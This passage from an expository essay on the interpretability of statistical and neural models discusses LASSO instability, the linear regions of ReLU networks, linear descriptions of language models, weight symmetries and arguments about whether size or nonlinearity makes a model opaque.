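The first sum runs over the cases and the second over the coefficients. The modeller sets λ, the strength of the penalty. Moving a coefficient away from zero adds λ per unit to the penalty, however small the move, so the coefficient stays at exactly zero unless the squared error falls faster than the penalty rises. Under the squared penalty of ridge regression, the first small step away from zero hardly raises the penalty, so ridge shrinks coefficients but rarely eliminates them.

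If x₁ and x₂ are duplicates, the LASSO penalty is 2λ for 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂, but 8λ for 5x₁ − 3x₂, which makes the same predictions. The LASSO therefore excludes large weights of opposite sign, but it doesn't determine whether to keep x₁, x₂ or both. Tibshirani proves that two LASSO solutions to the same problem never give one feature opposite signs, but they can keep different features. In an example with five observations and ten features, two algorithms both found optimal solutions, but one gave the fourth feature a coefficient of 0.497 and the other gave it 0.

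Tibshirani also shows that such ties have probability zero if the features follow a continuous distribution. They can still occur with discrete features, such as yes-or-no answers, and needn't be rare. *On the Distribution, Model Selection Properties and Uniqueness of the Lasso Estimator* (2017) gives an example in which the LASSO may keep the first of two features, the second, or both, for any outcome greater than 1 or less than −1.

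### Ten models of house prices

Even if the LASSO has a unique solution for every sample, the solution may vary widely between samples. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017) demonstrate this in *Machine Learning: An Applied Econometric Approach*. They predicted the logarithm of each home's value for 51,808 owner-occupied homes in the 2011 American Housing Survey from 150 variables, such as the number of rooms, the floor area and the region.

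They first fitted several kinds of model to 10,000 of the homes and tested them on the other 41,808. Ordinary least squares explained 41.7% of the variance in the test homes, the LASSO 43.3%, and a random forest of 700 trees 45.5%. The LASSO gave the number of dining rooms a coefficient of zero, but this doesn't show that dining rooms don't matter for prices once the other variables are known.

To check whether such conclusions are safe, Mullainathan and Spiess randomly divided all the homes into ten groups of about 5,000 and fitted a separate LASSO to each. According to their online appendix, they chose λ beforehand and used the same value for all ten, so retuning the penalty couldn't cause differences between the models. Each model left out more than half of the variables, but the omitted variables differed from group to group, with few stable patterns. The share of variance explained stayed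 roughly constant.

This happens because many of the variables can substitute for one another. Homes with more rooms usually have a larger floor area, so a model can predict about equally well from either, and which one the LASSO keeps depends on chance variation in the sample. An ordinary regression would show this uncertainty as large standard errors on both coefficients, but the LASSO gives a coefficient for one and a zero for the other. Standard errors for the LASSO are hard to calculate because they would also have to account for how it selects variables. Mullainathan and Spiess cite results by Leeb and Pötscher on conditions under which no method can estimate this uncertainty reliably.

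The comparison records only whether each coefficient was zero, so some of the variation may come from variables whose coefficients are tiny even when they aren't zero. A scientist would lose little by ignoring those. The result is still worrying because the conditions were favourable. Each model had more than 30 homes for every variable, so a shortage of data relative to the number of features can't be the main explanation. Correlation between features was enough to make the models select different variables, and this is more likely when there are many features, since each new one could substitute for those already in the model.

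### What sparsity restores

A sparse model restores some of the readability lost when a model has many features. A person can work through a weighted sum of eight features by hand, even if the modeller started with 500, and Lipton notes that people commonly consider sparse linear models more interpretable than dense ones for this reason. The LASSO can also produce a usable model when there are more features than cases. *Inference for High-Dimensional Sparse Econometric Models* (2012) assumes only that a few terms approximate the true function well, not that most of the true effects are exactly zero. It calls the best such set of terms the oracle model, because only an oracle could know in advance which terms belong to it.

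The features in a sparse model aren't necessarily the ones that matter. Mullainathan and Spiess discuss a theorem by Zhao and Yu under which the LASSO finds the right features, given enough data. The theorem requires that only a few features are relevant and, roughly, that no irrelevant feature is even moderately related to the relevant ones. House-price data don't seem to meet these conditions, and few datasets with many overlapping measurements will.

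The remaining coefficients may also be biased, because they partly reflect the effects of correlated features that the LASSO dropped. If it dropped the indicator for old age from a model of flu, for example, the coefficient on vaccination could change sign. Although the shorter equation is easier to read, a scientist could easily conclude from it, wrongly, that vaccination raises the risk of flu.

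It is an open question how often the world is sparse, meaning that only a few predictors matter. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri analysed six economic datasets with a method that estimates how many predictors a model should include, and in five of them it favoured models that were not sparse. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* (2020) repeated the analysis on five of the datasets after adding purely random variables. The method excluded them in only some of the datasets, so a result favouring many predictors is weaker evidence against sparsity than it first appears.

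Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, point out that whether a model is sparse depends on how the modeller codes the features. Suppose homes in the north and south cost 5 units more than homes on the coast. If the coast is the baseline category, the model needs two nonzero coefficients, 5 for the north and 5 for the south. If the north is the baseline, it needs only one, −5 for the coast, because the south costs the same as the north. Both versions describe the same function, and ordinary least squares gives the same predictions with either. But the LASSO penalty is twice as large in the first version, so LASSO's results can depend on the choice of baseline.

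Kolesár and colleagues measured how much such choices matter in three published studies that used the LASSO to select control variables. One study, of abortion and crime in US states, had expanded eight basic controls into 294 independent terms, with about 3 trillion equivalent ways to remove the redundant columns. Across a random sample of these, the estimated effect on violent crime ranged from −0.216 to −0.109, compared with a standard error of about 0.11. In another study, of wartime deaths among white soldiers and the jobs of Black workers in the American South, the estimate ranged from 0.242 to 0.657, a spread of about two and a half standard errors. Two tests of the sparsity assumption tended to reject it in all three studies.

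Kolesár and colleagues recommend ordinary least squares unless the number of controls is close to or exceeds the number of observations. They calculate that assuming sparsity improves precision little when there are far fewer controls than observations. If there are a fifth as many controls as observations and the errors have equal variance, it can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most a fifth. The student grades data has 32 features and 395 students, so a researcher who wants to interpret a coefficient would do better to keep all the features and report the standard errors, even though the equation is longer.

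## What is lost when nonlinear functions are composed?

A model with only two features can be hard to read if it passes them through several nonlinear functions in turn. Composing functions causes this difficulty only when some of them are nonlinear. If every layer of a deep network were linear, a scientist could read the whole network as a linear regression, no matter how many layers it had.

To see why, take a network with two layers and leave out the activation functions. The first layer computes W₁x + b₁ and the second computes W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. Multiplying out the brackets gives

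ŷ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The product W₂W₁ is a row of numbers, one for each feature, and the second bracket is a single number, so the expression is a weighted sum of the features plus an intercept. A third linear layer would only add another matrix to the product. Without its ReLUs, the illustrative network with 6,337 parameters would reduce to 32 coefficients and an intercept.

In a network with only linear layers, the separate weights would mean little. If a feature passes through a weight of 2 and then a weight of 3, its coefficient is 6, and weights of 1 and 6 would give the same coefficient. A scientist could read the product instead. With a ReLU between the layers, there is no fixed product to read, because the ReLU in effect multiplies a unit's value by 1 when the value is positive and by 0 when it is negative, and the sign depends on the input.

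### A network with two hidden units

A very small network is enough to show the consequences:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The table gives its values when each feature is 0 or 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of the features is 1. If the features recorded whether a patient takes each of two drugs, the model would predict an improvement from either drug alone but not from both together.

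Whether the output rises with x₁ depends on the sum of the features, even though all four weights from the features to the hidden units are +1. When x₁ + x₂ is below 0, both units are off and the slope in x₁ is 0. When the sum is between 0 and 1, only the first unit is on and the slope is +1. Above 1, both units are on and the slope is 1 − 2 = −1. Freiesleben and colleagues likewise say that, in the network that predicts mathematics grades, a high value of a single weight in the first layer might have a positive, neutral or negative effect on the prediction, depending on everything else in the model.

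A linear regression on the four points is easy to read but useless. The average output is 0.5 whether x₁ is 0 or 1, and the same is true of x₂, so the best linear model has both slopes zero and always predicts the average, ŷ = 0.5. Its mean squared error is 0.25, even though the two features completely determine the output. Removing the ReLUs from the network doesn't help either. With the same weights, the network reduces to 2 − x₁ − x₂, which predicts 2 for a patient who takes neither drug.

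Three predictions would determine a linear model with two features, but not this network. Its predictions at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 0, 1 and 1, which match ŷ = x₁ + x₂. At (1, 1), however, that equation gives 2 and the network gives 0. The network lacks the constant response that Räz finds only in linear models, and it isn't additive either, because the effect of x₁ depends on x₂.

### A different regression in each region

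The two-unit network is still linear in places. The lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 1 divide the plane into three parts, and within each part the output is a weighted sum. Every ReLU network is piecewise linear in this way. As long as a change in the input doesn't switch any unit on or off, the network's layers are all linear and are equivalent to a single linear layer. The areas where this holds are the network's *linear regions*.

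For a network with two hidden layers and a linear output, the coefficients within a region are

W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. This is the product of the weight matrices with the inactive units switched off. In the two-unit network, the output weights are 1 and −2. With only the first unit active, the coefficient on x₁ is 1 × 1 + 0 = 1. With both active, it is 1 × 1 − 2 × 1 = −1. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) uses the same product for other activation functions, with the slope of each unit's activation function in place of the ones and zeros. If those functions are smooth, the resulting linear model is only an approximation that holds close to the chosen input.

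A scientist can therefore have a true regression equation for any one case. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) describes how to get it by starting from an example and tracking which linear piece each layer uses. Applied to the network for mathematics grades, this would show how much one student's predicted grade rises with each extra point in Portuguese, and the answer would be exact until some unit switched. Another student might have a different equation. To know the whole function, the scientist would need the equation for every region and the location of every boundary.

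### How many regions are possible

A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ linear regions, because each region corresponds to a pattern of units being on or off. With a single hidden layer, the limit is usually much lower. Each unit switches on or off along a hyperplane. With two features, the hyperplane is a straight line, and N lines divide a plane into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 parts, so ten units give at most 56 regions. Two units could give four, but the two-unit network has only three because its lines are parallel.

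Extra layers can multiply the regions, which Montúfar and colleagues explain as folding. In the two-unit network, for example, as s = x₁ + x₂ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so s = 0.3 and s = 1.7 both give 0.3. A later layer that receives only this output must treat the two inputs the same way. Doubling the output and sending it through a second pair of units just like the first gives a function with two peaks between s = 0 and s = 2. Repeating this with a third pair gives four peaks. Ten pairs, or 20 hidden units, give 512 peaks, and the slope in x₁ alternates between +512 and −512.

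With folds of this kind, Montúfar and colleagues prove that a network with d features and L layers of n units can have at least

(n/d)^(d(L−1)) × M

regions, where n is a multiple of d and M is the most that a single layer of n units can have. For two features and four layers of eight units, this is 16³ × 37 = 151,552. A single layer with the same 32 units can have no more than 529. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) finds that the number of attainable regions also grows exponentially with depth in transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

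### How many regions occur

These figures are for carefully chosen weights, but training doesn't choose weights to maximise the number of regions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that when the weights are random, as they are before training, the average number of regions along a line through the feature space is proportional to the number of hidden units, whatever the depth. They then trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, and the number of regions along a line stayed close to the number of units throughout training.

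Hanin and Rolnick explain that a unit adds a boundary each time the sum inside it crosses zero. To add many boundaries, the sum has to cross zero repeatedly as the input changes, which takes either very steep slopes or close coordination between the units before it. Random weights rarely have these properties, and weights that do seem hard to find by gradient descent. The folded networks have these properties but are fragile. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the parameters of a network that computes a sawtooth with many teeth, most of the teeth disappeared. This is compatible with Montúfar and colleagues' earlier point that a small enough change to the parameters never removes a region, because the change may have to be very small.

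With more than one feature, the number of regions grows faster, though still not exponentially with depth. In a companion paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick argue that a random network with N units and d features has about Nᵈ/d! regions on average, provided N is much larger than d. A network with three layers of 20 units should then have about 60²/2 = 1,800 regions in a two-dimensional slice. In their digit-recognition networks, the number of regions began near the predicted value and changed little during training. It also stayed far below the theoretical maximum when the networks had to memorise random labels, even though more regions should help with that task.

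Researchers can now check such estimates exactly in small networks. *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists every region of a network with three features and three layers of 32 units, within a cube from −1 to 1 in each feature. The network had about 12,700 regions before training. After training on random labels it had between about 6,200 and 12,200, with fewer regions when there were more cases to memorise. By the formula of Montúfar and colleagues, with 32/3 rounded down to 10, a network of this shape can have more than 5 billion. Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so the exact numbers may not carry over to scientific data, but the counts there could be many times higher and still be far below 5 billion.

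(Counts from different papers aren't always comparable. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found many non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in use. The companion paper by Hanin and Rolnick counts patterns of active units, and two neighbouring patterns occasionally produce the same linear function.)

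Even "surprisingly few" regions are far too many to read. Hanin and Rolnick expect a random deep network to have about as many regions as a single-layer network with the same number of units. With 128 units and 32 features, a single-layer network has about 2 × 10³⁰ regions. The 395 students can occupy at most 395 of them, so almost all of the network's equations apply to no recorded student.

The number of regions is also a poor measure of how hard a function is to understand. Neighbouring regions usually differ in whether one unit is active, and switching one unit among many may barely change the coefficients. A network could approximate a smooth curve with a thousand short segments, and a scientist who saw the graph would see a curve. The difficulty depends on how much the coefficients differ between the regions where cases occur, and neither the number of regions nor a list of the weights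 shows that.

### Linear descriptions of language models

Language models predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Most use smooth activation functions and other nonlinear operations, so they aren't exactly linear in any region. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) nevertheless gives a way to write one prediction as a linear calculation. In many openly available models, every operation has the form A(x) · x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x. Golden runs the model on a text, freezes each A(x) at its value for that text, and multiplies the frozen matrices together. The result reproduces the model's output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in models with up to 14 billion parameters.

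This weighted sum is exact, but only for one text. For example, y = x² can be written as x · x, and freezing the first factor at x = 3 gives the linear function 3x. Both functions equal 9 at x = 3, but the slope of 3x is 3, while the slope of x² at that point is 6. Frozen coefficients therefore reproduce the prediction without showing how a small change in the input would affect it. Golden acknowledges this, calling the models "pointwise" linear and recomputing the matrices for every text. A ReLU network's local coefficients are better in this respect because they are true slopes and stay valid throughout a region.

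The linear description is also very large. In Llama 3.2 3B, one of the smaller models Golden examined, each token enters as a vector of 3,072 numbers and has its own matrix of 3,072 × 3,072 coefficients, so a text of eight tokens needs about 75 million coefficients. Golden makes the matrices more manageable by showing that a few directions account for most of each one and finding the words closest to those directions. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", these words include "bridge" and "Marin" on the input side and "most", the model's prediction, on the output side. Other directions have no clear relation to the text. Arcadia Science, a biology research company, has used exact linear maps of this kind to interpret nonlinear models of gene expression and of the link between genotype and phenotype.

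Another approach is to average many local descriptions into one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study from Anthropic, does this with the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes, one for each pair of an input and an output. The researchers calculated how small changes at a given layer affect the model's final layer, then averaged the slopes over 1,000 texts. They did this to isolate the model's general tendency to mention a concept, because the slopes from a single text also reflect how the model is using the concept in that text.

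*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) warns that an average Jacobian may not behave like any of the Jacobians it averages, and illustrates this with four open language models. The two-unit network has the same problem. If both features vary evenly and independently between 0 and 1, its slope in x₁ is +1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the other half. The average slope is 0, which would suggest that x₁ has no effect. According to the paper, averaging best preserves large effects that stay similar across contexts and token positions. The lens can therefore help identify a model's consistent tendencies, but it will tend to miss an effect whose direction depends on the rest of the text.

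### Writing out main effects and interactions

A scientist might instead try to write the function down in a form that shows what each feature does. Any function of d features, under mild conditions, can be split into a constant, a separate function for each feature, a function for each pair, and so on up to one function of all the features:

f = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…d(x₁, …, x_d)

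The constant is the average prediction. Each function of one feature, called a *main effect*, gives the average prediction at a value of that feature, minus the constant. The function for a pair gives the average prediction at the two features' values, minus the constant and both main effects. For a larger group, the constant and the functions for every smaller set of its features are subtracted in the same way.

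For the two-unit network on its four points, the constant is 0.5 and both main effects are zero. The interaction is +0.5 when the features differ and −0.5 when they are the same, so it accounts for all of the variation. This is why both coefficients in the linear regression were zero. But the result depends on which cases occur. If no patient took both drugs, x₁ + x₂ would fit every case without an interaction term.

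The number of terms is the number of ways to choose a group of features, including the empty group, which is 2ᵈ. Two features give four terms. With 32 features there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion:

| Features in the term | Number of terms |
|---|---|
| none (the constant) | 1 |
| one | 32 |
| two | 496 |
| three | 4,960 |
| four | 35,960 |
| sixteen | 601,080,390 |
| any number, in total | 4,294,967,296 |

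Each term is a function that may need its own graph, and nobody can draw the graph of a function of three or more features. An additive model needs only the 33 terms in the first two rows of the table. A network may not need many more if its higher interactions are negligible, but a single ReLU unit with weights on all 32 features can contribute to every term, so a reader can't tell from the formula which terms are safe to ignore.

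Restricting the function's shape makes its description finite but still long. Suppose a scientist approximates the network with a cubic polynomial, which allows interactions between at most three features. With 32 features, the polynomial has a constant, 32 linear terms, 528 quadratic terms, and 5,984 cubic terms, or 6,545 coefficients in total. Age appears in 561 of these terms, and the effect of one more year of age on the prediction for a given student could depend on all 561 coefficients.

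The total happens to be close to the network's 6,337 parameters, but polynomial coefficients are easier to compare than network weights. Two cubic polynomials that make the same predictions everywhere have the same coefficients, so two scientists can compare their equations term by term to see whether they agree. This doesn't work for networks, because two networks can make identical predictions with very different weights.

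### Why a single weight has no fixed meaning

A single weight in a network is hard to interpret partly because the order of the hidden units is arbitrary. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every prediction unchanged. Ten units can be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, and a network with two hidden layers of 64 units has (64!)² arrangements, or about 10¹⁷⁸. "The weight from age to the third unit" therefore refers only to a position in a file, and that position might hold a different weight in another copy of the same function.

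The size of a weight is also arbitrary. The rescaling that can distort a loss-landscape plot does not change any prediction, because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for any positive number c, and it works on a single unit or a whole layer. Changing a feature's units in a linear regression also rescales its coefficient, but the scientist knows those units and can convert between them. A hidden unit has no natural scale, so a large incoming weight does not indicate importance.

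Even the signs can differ. If the features are never negative, as with grades or counts, the two-unit network makes exactly the same predictions as

g(x₁, x₂) = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Weights into the first unit | +1 and +1 | +1 and +1 |
| Bias of the first unit | 0 | 0 |
| Weights into the second unit | +1 and +1 | −1 and −1 |
| Bias of the second unit | −1 | +1 |
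| Output weights | +1 and −2 | −1 and −2 |
| Output bias | 0 | 2 |

The first unit computes the same quantity in both networks, but it adds to the output in one and subtracts from it in the other. A reader who interpreted the first unit as a benefit in f would have to interpret it as a harm in g. Data with only non-negative features could not support one interpretation over the other, because both networks give the same output for every such input.

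Composing nonlinear functions makes it harder for scientists to build their knowledge into a model, as well as to learn from it. In Bayesian statistics, the modeller states before seeing the data which parameter values are plausible. A teacher might guess, for example, that the slope between Portuguese and mathematics grades lies between 0 and 1. *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (Bürkner, Scholz and Radev, 2022) notes that knowledge of a subject rarely helps in judging what a network's weights should be, so modellers usually choose these starting assumptions for computational convenience.

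None of these rearrangements changes the function over the inputs that can occur, so its predictions, slopes and boundaries stay the same. The symmetries therefore matter to a scientist who tries to interpret the weights one at a time, but not to one who studies how the network responds to its inputs.

### Quantities spread over many units

Hidden units might seem more useful to examine than weights, because reordering the units doesn't change what each one responds to, and rescaling changes only the strength of its response. If each unit measured something that scientists recognise, such as a student's family support, a network could be read as a chain of short regressions on meaningful quantities.

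Training doesn't usually produce such units. Networks tend to spread each quantity over many units and to use each unit for many quantities, which researchers call *distributed representation*. Suppose two nonnegative quantities a and b matter for a prediction, and two hidden units compute h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a + 2b. Neither unit measures a or b alone, but the next layer can recover both exactly, as a = 2h₁ − h₂ and b = h₂ − h₁, so the network doesn't need a separate unit for either.

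Freiesleben and colleagues describe a unit in an image-classifying network that responds to the heads of cats, the bodies of cars, and bees. Some training methods make it less likely that a single unit will stand for a single thing. Dropout, for example, switches off randomly chosen units during training, which makes the network more robust because it learns to predict well without relying on any one of them.

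Even when a unit tracks a recognisable quantity, switching the unit off may not remove that quantity. In the example above, h₁ rises with a, so a researcher might switch h₁ off to see what the network does without a. With a = 3 and b = 1, the units have values of 4 and 5. Setting h₁ to 0 changes the recovered a from 3 to −5 and the recovered b from 1 to 5, which alters both quantities without removing either. Freiesleben and colleagues cite experiments in which intervening on units that seemed to represent a concept generally did not change predictions as expected.

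They conclude that analysing single elements of such a model is hopeless. That is reasonable for individual weights and units, but it doesn't rule out analysing combinations of units. In the example, 2h₁ − h₂ measures a perfectly. The Jacobian lens likewise associates each word with a direction across many units, and other researchers are trying to translate such combinations into concepts. But there are unlimited possible combinations, and the meaningful ones aren't labelled in the architecture or the list of weights.

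## Is either property enough on its own to make a model opaque?

Writers on opacity often name high dimensionality and nonlinearity together without asking what each would do alone. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), for example, attributes the opacity of trained networks largely to their "extremely high dimensionality and nonlinearity", along with the partly random way training sets the weights. According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, philosophers still disagree about which features of a deep network are sufficient to make it opaque. If nonlinearity were enough, scientists who wanted a readable model would have to avoid nonlinear functions, but if only high dimensionality were enough, they could use such functions as long as the model stayed small.

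### Four properties that help a reader

Selbst and Barocas connect inscrutability with departures from four mathematical properties.

| Property | What it lets a reader do | An example without it |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Extend a known trend, because the output changes at a steady rate | One grain of rice, doubled daily, becomes more than 500 million grains on day 30 |
| Monotonicity | Know the direction of every change | A risk that falls with age and later rises |
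| Continuity | Expect small changes to have small effects | A fee that jumps at a certain income |
| Low dimensionality | Graph the model and keep its interactions in mind | A model with 32 features |

They count dimensionality in variables, not parameters. In their account, all four properties matter because they help a person work out a model's outputs mentally. They don't claim that lacking one of these properties is enough to make a model inscrutable, and that claim would be false. Räz points out that small decision trees generally lack linearity, monotonicity and continuity, yet people still find them easy to understand.

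### Adding one property at a time

Søgaard asks which properties of a deep network are sufficient for opacity. In thought experiments rather than trials with readers, Søgaard adds one property to a model that experts already consider transparent and judges whether the result is opaque. Removing a property from a deep network would be a poor test if opacity has several causes, because the others could keep the network opaque. Similarly, if a book is hard because of both its subject and its long sentences, shortening the sentences won't make it easy.

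A model can be nonlinear and still transparent. One of the starting models, for example, is a small decision tree with two features, colour and shape. For red objects, it outputs 1 for a cylinder and 0 for a box. For blue objects, it outputs the reverse. The tree is easy to follow, but no linear model can represent it. With blue and cylinder coded as 1, it is the same function as the two-unit network for patients taking two drugs.

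The other starting model is a small naive Bayes classifier, which treats each feature as separate evidence. If the word "good" appears in 40% of positive product reviews and 10% of negative ones, finding it in a review makes the odds that the review is positive four times as high. On a logarithmic scale, the classifier is a weighted sum. Søgaard makes it nonlinear by adding an easily understood step, which is to use it to find opinionated reviews, those with a very high or very low probability of being positive.

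A critic could reply that one nonlinear step is easy but a series of them is not. Søgaard answers with two steps in a row:

f(x) = 3x + 4 if x > 30, and x otherwise

g(x) = 4f(x) + 3 if f(x) > 15, and x otherwise

The final output is x when x is at most 15, 4x + 3 when x is between 15 and 30, and 12x + 19 when x is above 30. Søgaard calls these functions ReLUs, but they jump and a ReLU doesn't. As x passes 15, the output leaps from 15 to 63, and as x passes 30, it leaps from 123 to 379. The slip does little harm to the argument, because genuine ReLUs can produce the same three slopes:

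f(x) = x + 2 ReLU(x − 30)

g(x) = f(x) + 3 ReLU(f(x) − 15)

This time the outputs are x, 4x − 45 and 12x − 285, which are just as easy to work out. But two steps with one feature are a mild test of nonlinearity. Søgaard accepts that a long enough sequence of ReLUs would be opaque, but attributes this to the model's size.

To test whether size alone can make a model opaque, Søgaard imagines a naive Bayes classifier with millions of parameters that sorts film reviews. A reader can explain its verdict on a short review by saying that eight positive words outweighed four negative ones. As reviews get longer, the relevant words become too many to hold in short-term memory, and this kind of explanation fails. Readers could not follow a decision tree with millions of nested questions either. Søgaard concludes that size is sufficient for inference-opacity but nonlinearity is not, and proposes a "bold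 empirical hypothesis" that no small model is inference-opaque.

### What counts as size

Søgaard defines size as the number of parameters, but his test doesn't separate parameters from features. A naive Bayes classifier gets more parameters mainly by getting more features, and his argument about film reviews is about how many words a reader has to weigh. A decision tree, however, can grow without any new features. Suppose a tree predicts risk from age alone, with a thousand splits. Its nested questions would be too hard to follow, but a scientist could quickly understand its graph, which is shaped like a staircase.

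A long sequence of ReLUs doesn't need many parameters either. The folding network with 512 peaks consists of ten identical pairs of units, so a program could store one pair and apply it ten times. *Recurrent* networks likewise use the same weights at every step as they read a sequence one item at a time, so a longer sequence adds nonlinear steps but few or no parameters. If extra steps make such a model opaque, the number of parameters can't be the reason.

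The most extreme example comes from Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, who gives a smooth function with one feature and one fitted parameter that can reproduce any list of numbers:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) arcsin √α)

Here x is a position in the list, τ sets the accuracy, and α is the parameter, whose digits store the whole dataset. In decimal, for example, the number 0.274163 can store the values 0.27, 0.41 and 0.63. The number itself is close to the first value. Multiplying it by 100 and dropping the whole-number part gives 0.4163, which is close to the second, and doing the same again gives 0.63. Boué uses binary digits and then finds a smooth function with the same effect. Storing 1,000 values with eight binary digits each takes a parameter with about 2,400 decimal digits.

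No scientist would use this function, because it only memorises and can't predict new values. But it has a single parameter, α, and an expert who looked at it couldn't tell why the output at x = 612 is high or low. Søgaard could save the hypothesis by measuring a model's size as the number of digits needed to write it down, which would make Boué's model large.

### Small networks that are hard to explain

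*AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, is a more realistic test. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks. ARC's researchers have spent the most time on recurrent ReLU networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Numbers in the list | Hidden units | Parameters | Accuracy | How well ARC understands the network |
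|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Fully |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | Partly |

The researchers explained the smallest network by checking its six linear regions one at a time. In the 432-parameter network, they found units that track the largest number so far and others that track the largest number with one position left out. These account for only five of the 16 hidden units, and most of the others have denser connections that are harder to interpret.

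ARC sets a very high standard for an explanation. It must yield an estimate of the network's accuracy from the weights that is at least as good as one obtained by testing the network on random lists with the same amount of computation. An expert could fail to meet this standard and still be able to explain in general why the network gives its outputs. Readers of the forum LessWrong have also made progress since the release. In the thread *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, one reader reports that four units closely follow a weighted sum of the two largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The thread also describes hidden values that move in a spiral as the network reads the list, so that the angle records a position. Even so, Hilton (2026) said in an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, that such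 models "can be remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

The 432-parameter network is therefore not a clear counterexample to Søgaard's hypothesis, especially since he never specifies how small a small model is. But it does show that size isn't all that matters. A linear regression with 431 features also has 432 parameters. Nobody could keep them all in mind, but each coefficient would show exactly how the prediction responds to one feature, without months of research. The network's extra difficulty must therefore come from its repeated nonlinear steps.

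### Properties in combination

Søgaard considers the objection that deep networks are opaque because they combine several properties, including large size and nonlinearity. He replies that not all deep networks have them all, since some omit nonlinear activation functions, and that he has found no small opaque models in the literature.

The example of networks without nonlinear activations counts against his view. Without its ReLUs, the illustrative network with 6,337 parameters reduces to a linear regression with 33, so nonlinearity makes a network of this size much harder to read.

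If no small models were opaque, that would show only that the other properties aren't enough to make a model opaque without size. They might still make a large model much harder to read. Søgaard's test can't detect this because it adds each property separately to a transparent model, so it doesn't measure their combined effect.

Zerilli does give nonlinearity a role in large models, since he considers a large linear model intelligible and a deep network unintelligible. Søgaard objects that Zerilli's definition makes some very simple models unintelligible. Suppose a small naive Bayes classifier gives a probability, and a rule then reports "confident" if the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2. The combination is easy to follow, but because it is nonlinear, Zerilli's definition implies that nobody can inspect it. This is a good objection to the definition, which Zerilli's own examples of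 decision trees and random forests don't fit either.

Søgaard also argues that computer scientists can translate any deep network into a decision tree, so if networks are always unintelligible, trees must be too. This argument is weaker, because Zerilli could agree that a huge tree is unintelligible without saying the same of small ones. A tree that reproduces a ReLU network exactly needs at least one branch for each linear region. That means three branches for the two-unit network, which are easy to read, but something like 10³⁰ for the illustrative network, based on Hanin and Rolnick's estimate. The translation also shows how much nonlinearity contributes, since the ReLUs are what make the tree so large when the network has only a few thousand parameters.

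### Three kinds of readable nonlinear model

Linear regression has several properties that could each make it readable. By examining three kinds of model that lack some of these properties, Räz helps show which ones readers need.

A *decision tree* divides the feature space into boxes and predicts one number in each:

f(x) = Σ cᵢ · I(x ∈ Rᵢ)

The indicator I equals 1 if the case falls in box Rᵢ and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is the average outcome of the training cases in that box. To build the tree, the computer tries every split point of every feature, keeps the split that reduces the error most, and repeats this within each part. It then prunes splits that improve the fit too little to justify the added complexity. An invented tree for the students might predict a mathematics grade of 7 if the Portuguese grade is 10 or lower, and otherwise 13 for students with at most five absences and 11 for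 those with more. Raising the Portuguese grade from 10 to 11 then raises the prediction by 6 or 4 points, depending on absences, while raising it from 11 to 18 changes nothing.

People read a decision tree by starting at the top and answering questions until they reach one of the boxes in its partition. Each split cuts an existing box in two along one feature, so every box has a simple description, which might not be true of an arbitrary set of boxes. A reader can ignore any feature the tree doesn't use, so a small tree is readable even if the dataset has 500 features. A path with five questions about five features is a five-way interaction, but people can follow it because each answer is yes or no. This holds only for small trees, and a tree that grows without limit can fit any finite dataset perfectly, with as many boxes as that takes.

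A *generalized additive model*, or GAM, replaces each coefficient of a linear regression with a curve:

f(x) = α + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A common way to fit a GAM is *backfitting*. The computer fits one curve at a time while holding the others fixed, and cycles through the features until the curves stop changing. To read the model, a scientist plots each curve separately. The curve for absences might be flat up to five, fall steeply until 15 and then level off. The effect of two more absences then depends on how many a student already has, but not on age, parents' education or anything else. A GAM with many features and curves that rise and fall lacks three of the four properties in Selbst and Barocas's list (linearity, monotonicity and low dimensionality), but a reader can still tell exactly how the prediction responds to each feature.

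*Multivariate adaptive regression splines*, or MARS, allow some interactions. The model is

f(x) = β₀ + Σ βₘhₘ(x)

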